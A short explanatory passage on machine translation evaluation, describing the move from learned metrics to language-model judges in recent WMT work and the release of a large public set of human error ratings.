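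Developers are moving to language model judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade its own system. It cites *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), in which the older metrics YiSi, chrF and BERTScore ranked above recent trained metrics on single segments.

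Language-model judges have also replaced metrics inside translation systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidates two at a time and vote. They report a clear improvement over scoring each candidate separately. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a system trained partly with reinforcement learning and then graded by a language model, because the human results were not yet out. A judge used for both selection and grading can cause the same interference as a learned metric.

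The human ratings are now public. According to *In the Blind* (2026), they cover 48 systems and contain 561,481 marked errors, of which 49.1% are major. Raters recorded the severity of each error but not its type. Researchers can therefore use the data to test whether systems trained on metrics make more serious errors than others, but they would need further annotation to test whether those systems sacrifice accuracy for fluency.
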